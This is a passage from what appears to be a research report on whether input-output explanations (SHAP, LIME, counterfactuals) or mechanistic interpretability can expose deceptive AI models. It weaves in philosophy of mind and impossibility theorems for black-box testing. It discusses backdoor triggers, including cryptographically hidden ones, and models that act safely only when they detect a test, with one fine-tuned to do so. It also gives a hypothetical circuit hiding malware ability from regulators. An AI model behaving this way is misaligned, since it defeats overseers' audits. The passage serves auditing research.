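Piccinini and Craver disagree with Weiskopf about how closely the parts in a functional analysis must match physical parts, but they all have internal parts in mind, so neither side's position supports SHAP. The disagreement is even smaller for neural networks. Some philosophers require a mechanistic explanation to include every causally relevant part, and explanations of neural networks seem to fail this test because a network is a mathematical specification that computers simulate with matrix operations. Rabiza replies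 that these explanations are mechanism sketches, and that most of what they omit is hardware. The same computation could run on mechanical, electronic or magnetic devices, and someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer rarely needs to know the voltages. Most mechanistic interpretability is functional analysis in Cummins's sense, and on this view an accurate account of a circuit is also a mechanism sketch in Piccinini and Craver's sense.

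Multiple realisability also poses a problem for auditors, because if different mechanisms can produce the same deceptive behaviour, a detector that recognises the mechanism in one model may miss deception in another.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system takes three kinds of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply them to neural networks:

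- The computational level covers the goal of the computation, why it is appropriate, and the logic of the strategy for achieving it.
- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
- The implementation level covers how a physical device carries out those steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi put a network's matrix multiplications, and the chips that perform them, at the implementation level. Researchers already know essentially everything about that level in formal terms. White-box access therefore does not amount to an explanation, because an auditor with every weight in the model has a complete description at that level but may still have no idea what algorithm the weights implement.

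SHAP does not fit any of the three levels well. Its scores describe how outputs depend on inputs, which is useful evidence about what the system computes, but they don't show what the computation is for. A hidden objective concerns what the computation is for, so an auditor has to infer it from behaviour across many situations or from the underlying algorithm.

### Does deception depend on what happens inside?

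In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. His target is a definition inspired by the Turing test, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He describes a machine that would satisfy this definition:

1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour.
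2. They store the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence.
4. The judge replies, and the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences. This continues until the hour is up.

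The machine would pass the test, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they don't show how good the man is at chess.

Block accepts that intelligent systems may work differently from people internally. If humans met Martians, traded with them and enjoyed their films, and then learned that Martian psychology worked quite differently, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians were intelligent. But he claims that at least one kind of processing, looking up stored answers, is not intelligent, whatever behaviour it produces.

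No one could build Block's lookup-table machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block's argument needs only a machine that is possible in principle, but its impracticality is useful to an auditor. A language model that fits on a few disks cannot store a reply for every possible conversation, so it must compute many of its replies in some more compact way. An auditor can therefore use the model's behaviour and size to rule out a lookup table, but not to determine which of the many possible compact programs the model is running.

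In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the example gives no reason to think that internal processing matters in itself.

Block's argument is about intelligence, so it needs adapting to cover deception. If the programmers had filled the table with misleading sales talk, customers would form false beliefs. The programmers, not the machine, would have deceived them, because the machine has no goal that the false beliefs serve. Two language models could produce the same misleading sentence, one by repeating it from memorised training data and the other by working out which falsehood serves its goal.

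An older argument that Block reviews applies more directly to hidden goals. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that the behaviour a desire leads to depends on what else the agent believes and wants. Someone may groan because they are in pain, or because they have an overwhelming wish to appear to be. Similarly, honest-looking answers could come from a model with no hidden goal, or from one with a hidden goal and a strong reason to appear honest. Block counts this argument among the decisive objections to defining beliefs and desires by behaviour.

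Daniel Dennett took a very different view of goals. To adopt what he called the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as an agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour in many circumstances, the system really has those beliefs and goals, even if no separate item inside it *is* the goal. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* recounts Dennett's own example about Martians. If they reached Earth and started invading, the case for treating them as agents would be overwhelming, even if people knew almost nothing about their internal workings.

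If Block's reasoning extends to deception, an auditor who sees only outputs is missing part of what makes a model deceptive or honest. On Dennett's view, outputs are enough, but the relevant pattern includes what the model would do in untested situations. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, its overall pattern is deceptive, but the auditor has seen only the good behaviour. A follower of Dennett therefore also has a strong reason to look inside the model, because its internals may help to predict how it would behave in situations the auditor hasn't tested.

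The two views differ mainly in unusual cases. Suppose researchers found something in a model that looked exactly like a plan to mislead its users, but the model would not act on it under any circumstances. It would be hard to call this a deceptive goal on Dennett's view, but someone who identifies goals with internal states might well call it one and want it removed.

*Against Coercion* (2026) takes a position in between. It follows the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a mental state is a physical state picked out by its functional role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. An intention to deceive would then be whatever internal state has that role, and an auditor could look for it. *Against Coercion* cites interpretability research as evidence that language models have internal states with roles like those of human concepts. It relies particularly on the recent discovery of "J-space",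 an internal workspace in advanced models, and concludes that processes analogous to human deliberation determine what current models write. It acknowledges that this is a philosophical reading of the research and that the extent of the similarity is still unknown. Even if this reading is correct, it provides no evidence that models deliberate about how to deceive.

### What the study of mechanisms adds

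Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, seek functional understanding and think mechanistic methods are the way to get it. They accept that LIME helps people compare classifiers and that counterfactuals help people respond to decisions. But neither method explains how a model's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, or predicts what the model will do in new situations, and Kästner and Crook argue that applying many such methods separately would not fill the gap. They think safety requires this kind of understanding, and cite Article 14 of the AI Act, under which human overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. They may be reading too much into Article 14, since good testing also reveals capacities and limitations.

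Kästner and Crook's main example of a failure is CLIP, an image model. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights important parts of the image would point to the label, but would not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. By studying the network, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other cases. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed the problem. That is plausible, but the test itself needs only a pen and some paper, so knowing the mechanism helped here by suggesting what to test.

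Their example of success is a circuit for detecting curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers generated images that strongly activated individual neurons, grouped the neurons by what they responded to, and traced the connections back to the input. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. To rule out that the neurons recognised only particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial images with different colours and fills. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand, following their explanation, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original.

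This last step is an impressive test, because a wrong explanation would probably have failed. But curves are among the simplest visual concepts, and the researchers could draw as many as they liked. A similar test for deception would mean building a deceptive circuit by hand from an explanation and checking that it deceived people in the same situations as the original. Kästner and Crook describe mechanistic research as costly and complementary to the usual tools, and accept that the expense may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

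In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Alex Grzankowski argues that behavioural tests alone cannot establish whether a language model is intelligent, because it also matters how the model gets from input to output. He proposes answering the question through inner interpretability, his term for work on activations and weights.

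In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) cite Grzankowski among those who contrast inner workings with outward behaviour. They call a sharp division between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best. Researchers learn what needs explaining by studying behaviour, which also narrows down the possible mechanisms because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. For example, the multiplication program that adds repeatedly slows down with large numbers, while the one that uses a table does not, so timing is evidence about the algorithm even though the answers are identical. An auditor who suspects deception should likewise look for unusual failures and edge cases before deciding which parts of a model to examine. But this kind of behavioural study involves forming and testing hypotheses about mechanisms, which is very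 different from running SHAP on a refused loan.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the boundary more firmly. For them, an explanation counts as mechanistic only if it meets four criteria:

- It explains the neural network itself, not the surrounding software.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It gives a continuous chain of causes, without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

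SHAP scores fail the third criterion because they contain no steps between input and output. LIME arguably fails the second as well, because its coefficients belong to a simple substitute model and may not correspond to anything in the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two senses of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. If someone explained the table-based multiplication program as repeated addition, the explanation would predict every answer correctly but still be false. An auditor looking for a hidden objective needs explanatory faithfulness.

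They adopt a similarly strict test for what a model represents, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose an auditor believes that a pattern of activations represents the fact that an account has a fee. The test has three conditions. A probe should be able to read the fee from the pattern. Removing that information should make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. And it should be possible to make the model wrong about the fee by swapping in activations from a different case. A successful probe meets only the first condition.

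Explanations that meet the first of the four criteria cover a single network, but people usually interact with systems in which a model uses tools, searches for information or works with other models. Such explanations may miss behaviour that arises from the whole system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this, and also that the field depends on an unproven conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. If a model relied heavily on concepts that no human could grasp, even a perfect method for extracting its algorithm might not help an auditor.

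Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one ideal explanation in terms of its learned structures, which researchers are trying to recover. But Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have one true decomposition, and think the best way to divide up a network depends on what researchers want to do. Sparse autoencoders illustrate the problem. In one study that Rabiza describes, researchers at Anthropic used one to break down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and they could make the breakdown coarser or finer by changing the number of features. If Williams and colleagues are right, the result "we found no feature for deception" is always relative to one way of dividing up the network, and an auditor should ask whether it holds under others.

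Researchers have in fact published incompatible mechanistic accounts of the same model, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *Evaluating Explanations*. They propose several criteria for choosing between rivals. One is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. For an explanation *E*, this means that no small edit to *E* would increase

$$\log(\mathrm{Acc}(E))-k(E)$$

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that *E* gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is the complexity of *E*. This is a useful discipline for claims about deception. "The model has a secret goal" is very easy to vary, because its supporters can treat false answers as lies and true answers as attempts to build trust. A specific circuit with specific predicted effects is much harder to rescue.

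### From a circuit to an intention

Even if mechanistic interpretability gave an auditor a correct, detailed account of a model's circuits, it might still not be clear which of them, if any, amounts to an intention to deceive. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* sets out this difficulty. Calling a model strategically deceptive is an *intentional* description, because it attributes beliefs and aims to the model, including beliefs about what others believe. Accounts of circuits and features are *algorithmic*. Interpretability researchers have worked almost entirely on algorithmic descriptions, and the essay argues that they have neglected how to connect these to intentional ones.

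The most convenient possibility is a simple correspondence, in which one internal variable matches one intentional state. The direction that controls whether a model refuses a request is a promising example. But there are others:

- An intention might consist of several simpler states, each with its own mechanism.
- A model might represent the same fact in several places, or use different algorithms depending on how a question is phrased.
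- The intention might exist only in the operation of the whole system. A chess program that searches through possible moves "knows" that one move is better than another, but no single variable in the search contains that knowledge.

In the third case, looking for the deception circuit would be like the mistake of Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

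The essay suggests breaking an AI model's strategic deception down into abilities that researchers could study separately, including modelling the world, itself and the user, pursuing long-term goals, and hiding its reasoning. This is a functional analysis of the kind Cummins described. Its advantage is that current models already have some of these abilities. The danger is that all of them have innocent uses, as when a good tutor models what a student believes.

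A commenter on the essay suggested that if researchers can find what a model believes, they can flag every case in which it believes one thing and says another, without a theory of intention. One of the essay's writers replied that this may work for fixed facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, but could be much harder for beliefs such as "this safeguard is adequate". The method would also miss a model that says whatever the user wants to hear without keeping track of whether it is true. The same writer conceded, however, that simple correspondences may exist for some important states, and that a probe trained on examples of one undesirable behaviour might not need a solution to the general problem. This is a substantial concession, because a detector could be useful long before anyone can explain why it works, although it would be hard to know when to stop trusting it.

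Williams and colleagues add that standard philosophical definitions of deception and lying require intentions, beliefs or the ability to make assertions, and that it is controversial whether language models have these. Researchers could weaken the definition, for example by counting any persistently misleading output as deception. But then a model's effect on users would be enough to establish deception, and researchers would have less reason to look for it inside the model. Philosophers working on belief suggest that an internal state can be more or less belief-like depending on how many conditions it meets, such as driving behaviour. This approach seems sensible for auditors, who can report how much of the case for deception they have established without deciding whether models have minds.

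Even when developers understand a circuit well, they must still judge whether to remove it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all withhold information. The first detects regulators and hides the model's ability to write malware from them. The second hides the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A detector might flag all three as deceptive, but developers should obviously remove only the first.

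### What each explanation commits its author to

| Explanation | What is true of the model if the explanation is correct | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP or LIME scores | The output depends on these inputs to this degree, given the analyst's choices | Any internal process that produces the same dependence |
| Counterfactual | This change to the input would have changed the output | Other changes would also have worked, for unrelated reasons |
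| Successful probe | The activations contain information about this property | The model does not use the information |
| Circuit | These parts produce this behaviour by these steps, on the inputs studied | Other parts take over on other inputs |
| Intentional description | The model acts this way because of what it believes and wants | Many different mechanisms |

An accusation of deception belongs in the last row, but evidence for it can come from several of the others. If a chatbot tells customers that an account is free when it is not, an auditor who wants to call this deception would want to show that the model represents the real fee, uses this information in choosing its answer, and would give the correct fee if the false answer no longer served its goal. The first two claims are about the model's internals. The auditor can test the third from outside by changing whether the false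 answer serves that goal, provided that the model does not recognise the test.

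## What can be proved about explanations built from inputs and outputs

### Two models with the same outputs

Suppose two models give the same output on every input. A model-agnostic method gets the same numbers from both, so if the analyst makes the same choices about background data and random sampling, it must return the same explanation. That explanation therefore cannot prove that either model has a property the other lacks. This holds for every model-agnostic method, including those not yet invented.

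Sundararajan and colleagues made this a requirement for attributions partly because two training runs can end with different weights that compute the same function.

Like Block's lookup-table machine and the two multiplication programs, the systems in *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) show that identical answers can come from different processes. The paper's two systems do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. One looks up each answer in a stored table, while the other applies a rule shared across inputs. Editing them would reveal the difference, because changing one table entry can leave the other answers unchanged, while changing the rule alters many answers at once.

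In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a recurrent network, in which signals loop back, with a feed-forward chain, in which signals only move forward. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks respond with exactly the same probabilities, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. He, Wu and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it at any one delay the experimenter picks. An experimenter who could also read the output at other times might still tell the two apart.

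Ordinary training can produce such differences without anyone planning them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) studies small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so the complete input-output function is a picture, in this case of a skull. A conventionally trained network can match the picture at every pixel, but internally it usually handles the two halves of the skull through two separate pathways that are tangled together, and never represents the skull's symmetry.

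A model harms people through its outputs, so a hidden mechanism is not dangerous in itself. Someone who had the model's complete input-output function, covering every conversation, document and tool result it could ever receive, could look up every harmful act. Two models with the same complete function would do exactly the same harm, even if one used a stored table and the other a shared rule. This difference would start to matter if somebody changed the models, since further training might affect the table and the rule quite differently.

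The equal-function argument is therefore conclusive about mechanisms but has much less bearing on safety. The bigger problem for safety is that an examiner only ever has a sample of the function's inputs and outputs.

### A rare trigger and the cost of finding it

Suppose a lending model approves an application if *a* = 1, meaning the applicant has enough income, or if *t* = 1, meaning the application contains an irrelevant detail called the trigger. Half of all applicants have *a* = 1, one in 1,000 has *t* = 1, and the two are independent, so the model approves 50.05% of applicants.

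Interventional SHAP divides the gap between a decision (1 for approval) and this average:

| Applicant | Score of *a* | Score of *t* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *t* = 0 | 0.49975 | −0.00025 |
| *a* = 0, *t* = 1 | −0.24975 | 0.74925 |

The largest number, 0.74925, is the mean of the gains from revealing *t* before and after *a* = 0. Revealing *t* first raises the average output from 0.5005 to 1, a gain of 0.4995. Revealing *a* = 0 first lowers the average to 0.001, and revealing *t* then raises it to 1, a gain of 0.999.

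SHAP works well on the second applicant, giving the trigger by far the highest score, but an examiner would have to choose that applicant to see it. For the first applicant, a much more typical case, the trigger's score would round to zero at two decimal places. An analyst who estimated the averages from 100 past applications would probably get exactly zero, since there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 contains the trigger.

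The difficulty is therefore finding an application that contains the trigger. If one application in 1,000 contains it and an examiner draws *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (0.999)^*n*, which is about 63% for 1,000 applications and 95% for 3,000. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that an examiner needs about ln(1/*η*)/*ε* random queries to keep the chance of missing a trigger of frequency *ε* to at most *η*. In this example, 99% confidence takes about 4,600 queries.

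The same arithmetic lets black-box testing put an upper limit on how often improper approvals occur, though it can't show that they never do. If an examiner tests 3,000 random applications and finds no improper approval, they can say with 95% confidence that such approvals make up less than about one in 1,000 applications of that kind.

Whether that is good enough depends on how severe the harm could be. One in 1,000 may be fine for a bank that worries about a few bad loans. For systems that could cause severe harm, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) puts the usual standard at failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and notes that no known method in conventional safety-critical engineering reaches it through black-box testing alone. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a billion takes about three billion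 tests without a failure. A bank could conceivably run a small credit model on three billion invented applicants, but nobody could run that many tests on a language model that works for an hour on each task.

Random testing is a crude way to search. The lending model has only two yes-or-no inputs, so four queries would cover every case, and a skilled examiner of a larger model would try suspicious inputs first. Srivastava proves that this skill doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose triggers are assigned at random, so that each input has probability *ε* of being one. Whatever the examiner has learned from earlier answers, the next new query still has probability *ε* of hitting a trigger, and *m* queries succeed with probability at most *mε*. Real triggers probably have more pattern than this, and an examiner might guess one that is a date or the name of a regulator. Srivastava also shows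 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could build a model whose trigger no outside tester could find in any feasible time without a secret key.

A certified rate also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow and that someone then buys in a snowy region. Let *ε* be the trigger's share of test inputs, *δ* its share of inputs in real use, *L* the difference in average harm between inputs with and without it (on a scale from 0 to 1), and *m* the number of random tests. Compare a safe model with one that fails only on the trigger. Whatever method an examiner uses to estimate the harm in real use, for at least one of the two models

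$$\text{average error}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose it snows on one test drive in 1,000 but on 40% of the owner's drives, and the car always fails in snow. After 100 test drives, the examiner's estimate of the failure rate must be wrong by at least 9 percentage points on average, either for this car or for a safe one. After 3,000 test drives, the minimum error drops to half a percentage point. More testing helps here because it sometimes snows on test drives.

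### What an explanation rules out

How much an explanation reveals depends on what its recipient already knows about the model. In the lending example, an examiner might know the population figures and that the model is some yes-or-no rule on *a* and *t*. Eight such rules approve the first applicant, but only one of them gives *t* a score of −0.00025. The exact scores for this one ordinary applicant therefore reveal the whole model, including the trigger. An examiner who knows nothing about the model's form could not infer this from the same scores.

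Günther and colleagues turn this idea into a general theory. They start with a class of functions *F*, which contains every model that the recipient considers possible. The recipient learns the model's output at a point *x*₀ and then receives an explanation *E*. Each step removes some candidates:

$$F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in F:\ g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in F_{\text{predict}}:\ E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

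The first set contains the functions that agree with the real model *f* on this one output. The second contains those that would also have received the same explanation.

An explanation can make the second set smaller by removing only candidates that hardly matter. A decision tree, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so learning that the gradient at *x*₀ is zero rules out only the trees that switch from one output to another at exactly that point. Günther and colleagues therefore consider a random sample of other applicants and every pattern of outputs that the model could give them. The explanation is *informative* if, with probability above zero, it rules out a pattern that was possible before. If it is uninformative, then for practically any list of other applicants, every pattern that was possible before the explanation remains possible after it.

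Their theorems show that the usual methods fail this test when the class of possible models is rich, and pass it when the class is simple:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function whose gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| Interventional SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
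| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | No such result | A decision tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the closest | No such result | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

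Each anchor's if-then rule comes with the share of people matching it who get the same decision as the applicant.

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that the scores at *x*₀ depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one exact value with *x*₀. If the features are continuous, such as income measured to a fraction of a penny, other applicants almost certainly share no value with this one. A deep enough tree can then put a tiny box around each of them and output anything inside the boxes without changing the SHAP scores. The proof does not apply to yes-or-no features like *a* and *t*, because people often share those values.

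SHAP also fails for additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. This is more surprising, because SHAP recovers those contributions exactly, so additive models ought to be its best case. It fails if each contribution can be an arbitrarily complicated function of its feature, because knowing the contribution's value for one applicant then places no constraint on its value for the next.

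Counterfactuals can guarantee more than the abstract of the paper suggests. If the bank can guarantee that £45,000 is the *nearest* income that would have secured the loan, the applicant learns that no closer income would have worked. That guarantee covers a whole region of inputs, and it holds even for very complicated models. Günther and colleagues point out that, in practice, banks would find counterfactuals with search programs that offer no such guarantee. An outside examiner could not supply it through queries either, because a finite number of queries cannot rule out a closer solution unless the examiner knows something about how quickly the model's output can change.

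Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, provided the rules do not overlap). Someone who receives 10,000 SHAP explanations learns the 10,000 outputs that came with them, but can't rule out anything further from the scores.

These strong results concern only what an explanation can rule out with certainty. Someone who thinks that trees with tiny boxes around individual applicants are unlikely to arise in training could still reasonably learn a lot from SHAP, and Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work. They prove their results only for tabular data and leave text and language models open. A large language model can represent far more complicated functions than a shallow tree, so it would be surprising if its explanations were more informative, but nobody has shown within the framework that they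 aren't.

The positive results are also modest, because an explanation counts as informative even if it constrains the model only in a tiny region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They advise telling recipients something about how simple or stable the model is, along with the explanation.

This advice is in some tension with the suggestion from IAIS, the insurance supervisors' association, that insurers might deploy complex systems on condition that they use tools such as Shapley values. SHAP's guarantee is weakest for those systems. If a supervisor insisted on simple models, the explanations would support firmer conclusions but would also be less necessary.

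### When attributions do no better than guessing

People usually read an attribution to answer a particular question, such as whether a higher income would have helped or whether the model uses a feature at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether SHAP and integrated gradients can answer such questions. It cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured result. This inference is natural, but it is wrong in general.

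Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. *Completeness* means that the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over some baseline data. *Linearity* here means that if the features do not interact, each one gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

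The user wants to decide between two accounts of how the model responds when one feature changes slightly, for example that the output rises or that it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues judge any rule for reading the scores by its worst-case sensitivity (how often it detects the second behaviour when it is there) and its worst-case specificity (how often it correctly says that it is absent). They prove that

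$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A rule that detects 90% of the models in which more income hurts the applicant will, in the worst case, also wrongly flag at least 90% of the models in which more income helps. Flagging models by flipping a biased coin, without examining them, can match this bound: a coin that lands heads 90% of the time would flag, on average, 90% of each group.

This is because completeness requires the scores to add up to a difference from the baseline average, so they depend on what the model does far from the applicant. One can fix any behaviour near the applicant and adjust the model elsewhere to give income any score. Income can therefore have the same score in two models even though a raise would help the applicant under one and hurt them under the other. The construction needs a continuous feature, some baseline data outside the region near the applicant,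 and a class of models rich enough to include piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet the last condition.

Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the curves *ax*^*n* − *x* with a random coefficient *a*, they prove that under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the actual slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, then checked the predictions by changing the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of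 the tabular datasets, but no method did much better on images.

The success of plain gradients is consistent with Günther and colleagues' finding that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions. A gradient correctly describes the model's response to a small enough change, but nobody can say how small without knowing more about the model, and another applicant chosen at random may differ from the first by much more than that.

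Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem is the scores, not black-box access. An examiner can change the ten pixels where a watermark appears and watch the output to find out whether a model responds to any of them. About 20,000 runs would give no false alarms and detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves by over 1% when a pixel changes by 5%. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but SHAP cannot offer a guarantee of this kind. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot treats regulators differently would learn more from running the same prompts with and without the word "regulator" than from an attribution score for that word.

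### Explanations from a provider nobody trusts

The discussion so far has assumed that the explanations are honest. But a company that wants its hiring model to look fair controls both the model and the explanation software, and may report whatever reasons sound best. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether recipients could catch the company by pooling their explanations.

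In this set-up, each explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that supposedly matches the model inside that region. The auditor has a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and cannot choose whom to ask about. To check one applicant's rule, the auditor looks at the other applicants in the sample who fall inside the same region and counts how often the rule gets their decisions wrong. The auditor is trying to estimate how many explanations have an error rate above some threshold.

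This works only if other applicants fall inside the region. Let *λ* be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs roughly 1/*λ* data points in the worst case, and that a number proportional to 1/*λ* is enough.

For data with many features, *λ* can be extremely small. They construct an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If an explanation uses a linear rule within a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 features, that is fewer than one person in a billion. An explanation that covers so few people may be perfectly accurate, but no real group of applicants would be large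 enough to check it.

The spheres are artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that gradient methods and LIME have the same problem on images, where hardly any other natural photograph falls within the region that an explanation describes. They expect anchors to remain checkable on tables with few features. Their framework does not cover SHAP, because SHAP scores do not come with a region or a rule to test, so an auditor who receives them cannot make even this basic check.

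They conclude that customers, even if a campaign group organises them, can never be certain that such explanations are honest, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. This supports the CJEU's decision in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case to let a court or data protection authority see what the company withholds from the customer. An auditor who could send the model any input could test thousands of invented applicants inside a single region. That requires only black-box access, so the result is not yet an argument for mechanistic interpretability. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match the decisions, and a company could still mislead people by choosing which accurate rules to report.

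### When the model responds to the test

Everything so far assumes that the model gives an examiner the same answer it would give anyone else. A model with a hidden objective might instead behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Its bad behaviour would then appear when those signs are absent, which may be the most common condition in real use and the hardest for an examiner to create.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. In each of 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the safe bridge. In real use, guardrails are present only half the time. Consider three agents:

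- One avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails.
- One navigates by the guardrails and blunders into the lava without them.
- One prefers short routes and has learned to take the safe path only where guardrails are dense, and a risky shortcut elsewhere.

All three agents pass every test, so the results don't distinguish the first from the second, which is incompetent, or the third, which is closer to deceptive. Testing them on another 1,000 layouts with guardrails wouldn't help, but a few layouts without guardrails would expose both faulty agents.

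Santos-Grueiro's main theorem generalises this. It assumes that an examiner sees a model's behaviour in only finitely many situations, and that two possible models behave identically in those situations, given the signs of testing present there, but differently elsewhere. No test based on the observed behaviour can then tell the two apart. The proof is almost immediate because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and does not claim that any particular released model belongs to such a pair, although there is evidence that language models adapt to being assessed. To show that the assumption is realistic, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverge when the prompt did so less explicitly.

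Each random application had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the rare trigger in the lending model, so running more tests made finding it more likely. But if every test carries the sign that the model responds to, the chance of exposure is zero however many tests are run.

Running SHAP or LIME on the test prompts does not solve this problem, because the scores describe the behaviour that the model shows in tests. LIME is a partial exception because it deletes parts of the input. If the model recognises a test by a single phrase, such as "this is an evaluation", deleting that phrase might change the answer, and the phrase would get a high score. But if the model relies on something diffuse, such as the artificial neatness of the whole scenario, it would still recognise the test after a few words were removed.

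Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let *R* be the setting (a test or real use, equally likely), *Z* everything the model can observe about it, and *I*(*Z*; *R*) the information that *Z* carries about *R*, measured in nats. Let *V* be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Then

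$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

If the model's observations carry only 0.005 nats of information about whether it is in a test, no type of behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in testing. This limit is encouraging because it holds whatever the model's goals are and gives examiners a reason to make tests realistic. But to lower the limit to one action in 1,000, examiners would have to reduce that information by a factor of 10,000. They would also have to measure it, and a model might pick up on signs they have not noticed.

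*Position* (2026), a paper on what governance requires of AI testing, rates behavioural evidence as insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. This rating is a judgement, but the proofs support it for models that can recognise tests. How much this limitation matters in a given case depends on whether the examiner can recreate the conditions under which the model would misbehave. Removing guardrails from a simulated grid is easy, but it is far harder to convince a capable model that it has unsupervised control of a bank's payments when it does not, and giving it real control to see what it does would be reckless.

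## What can be proved about explanations built from internals

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on any input, so white-box access includes everything that black-box access offers. But an examiner still needs a method for turning the weights into an explanation of what the model does. Researchers have shown that many incompatible explanations of the same network can meet the criteria of the usual methods, and sometimes a wrong one does.

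### Many circuits for one behaviour

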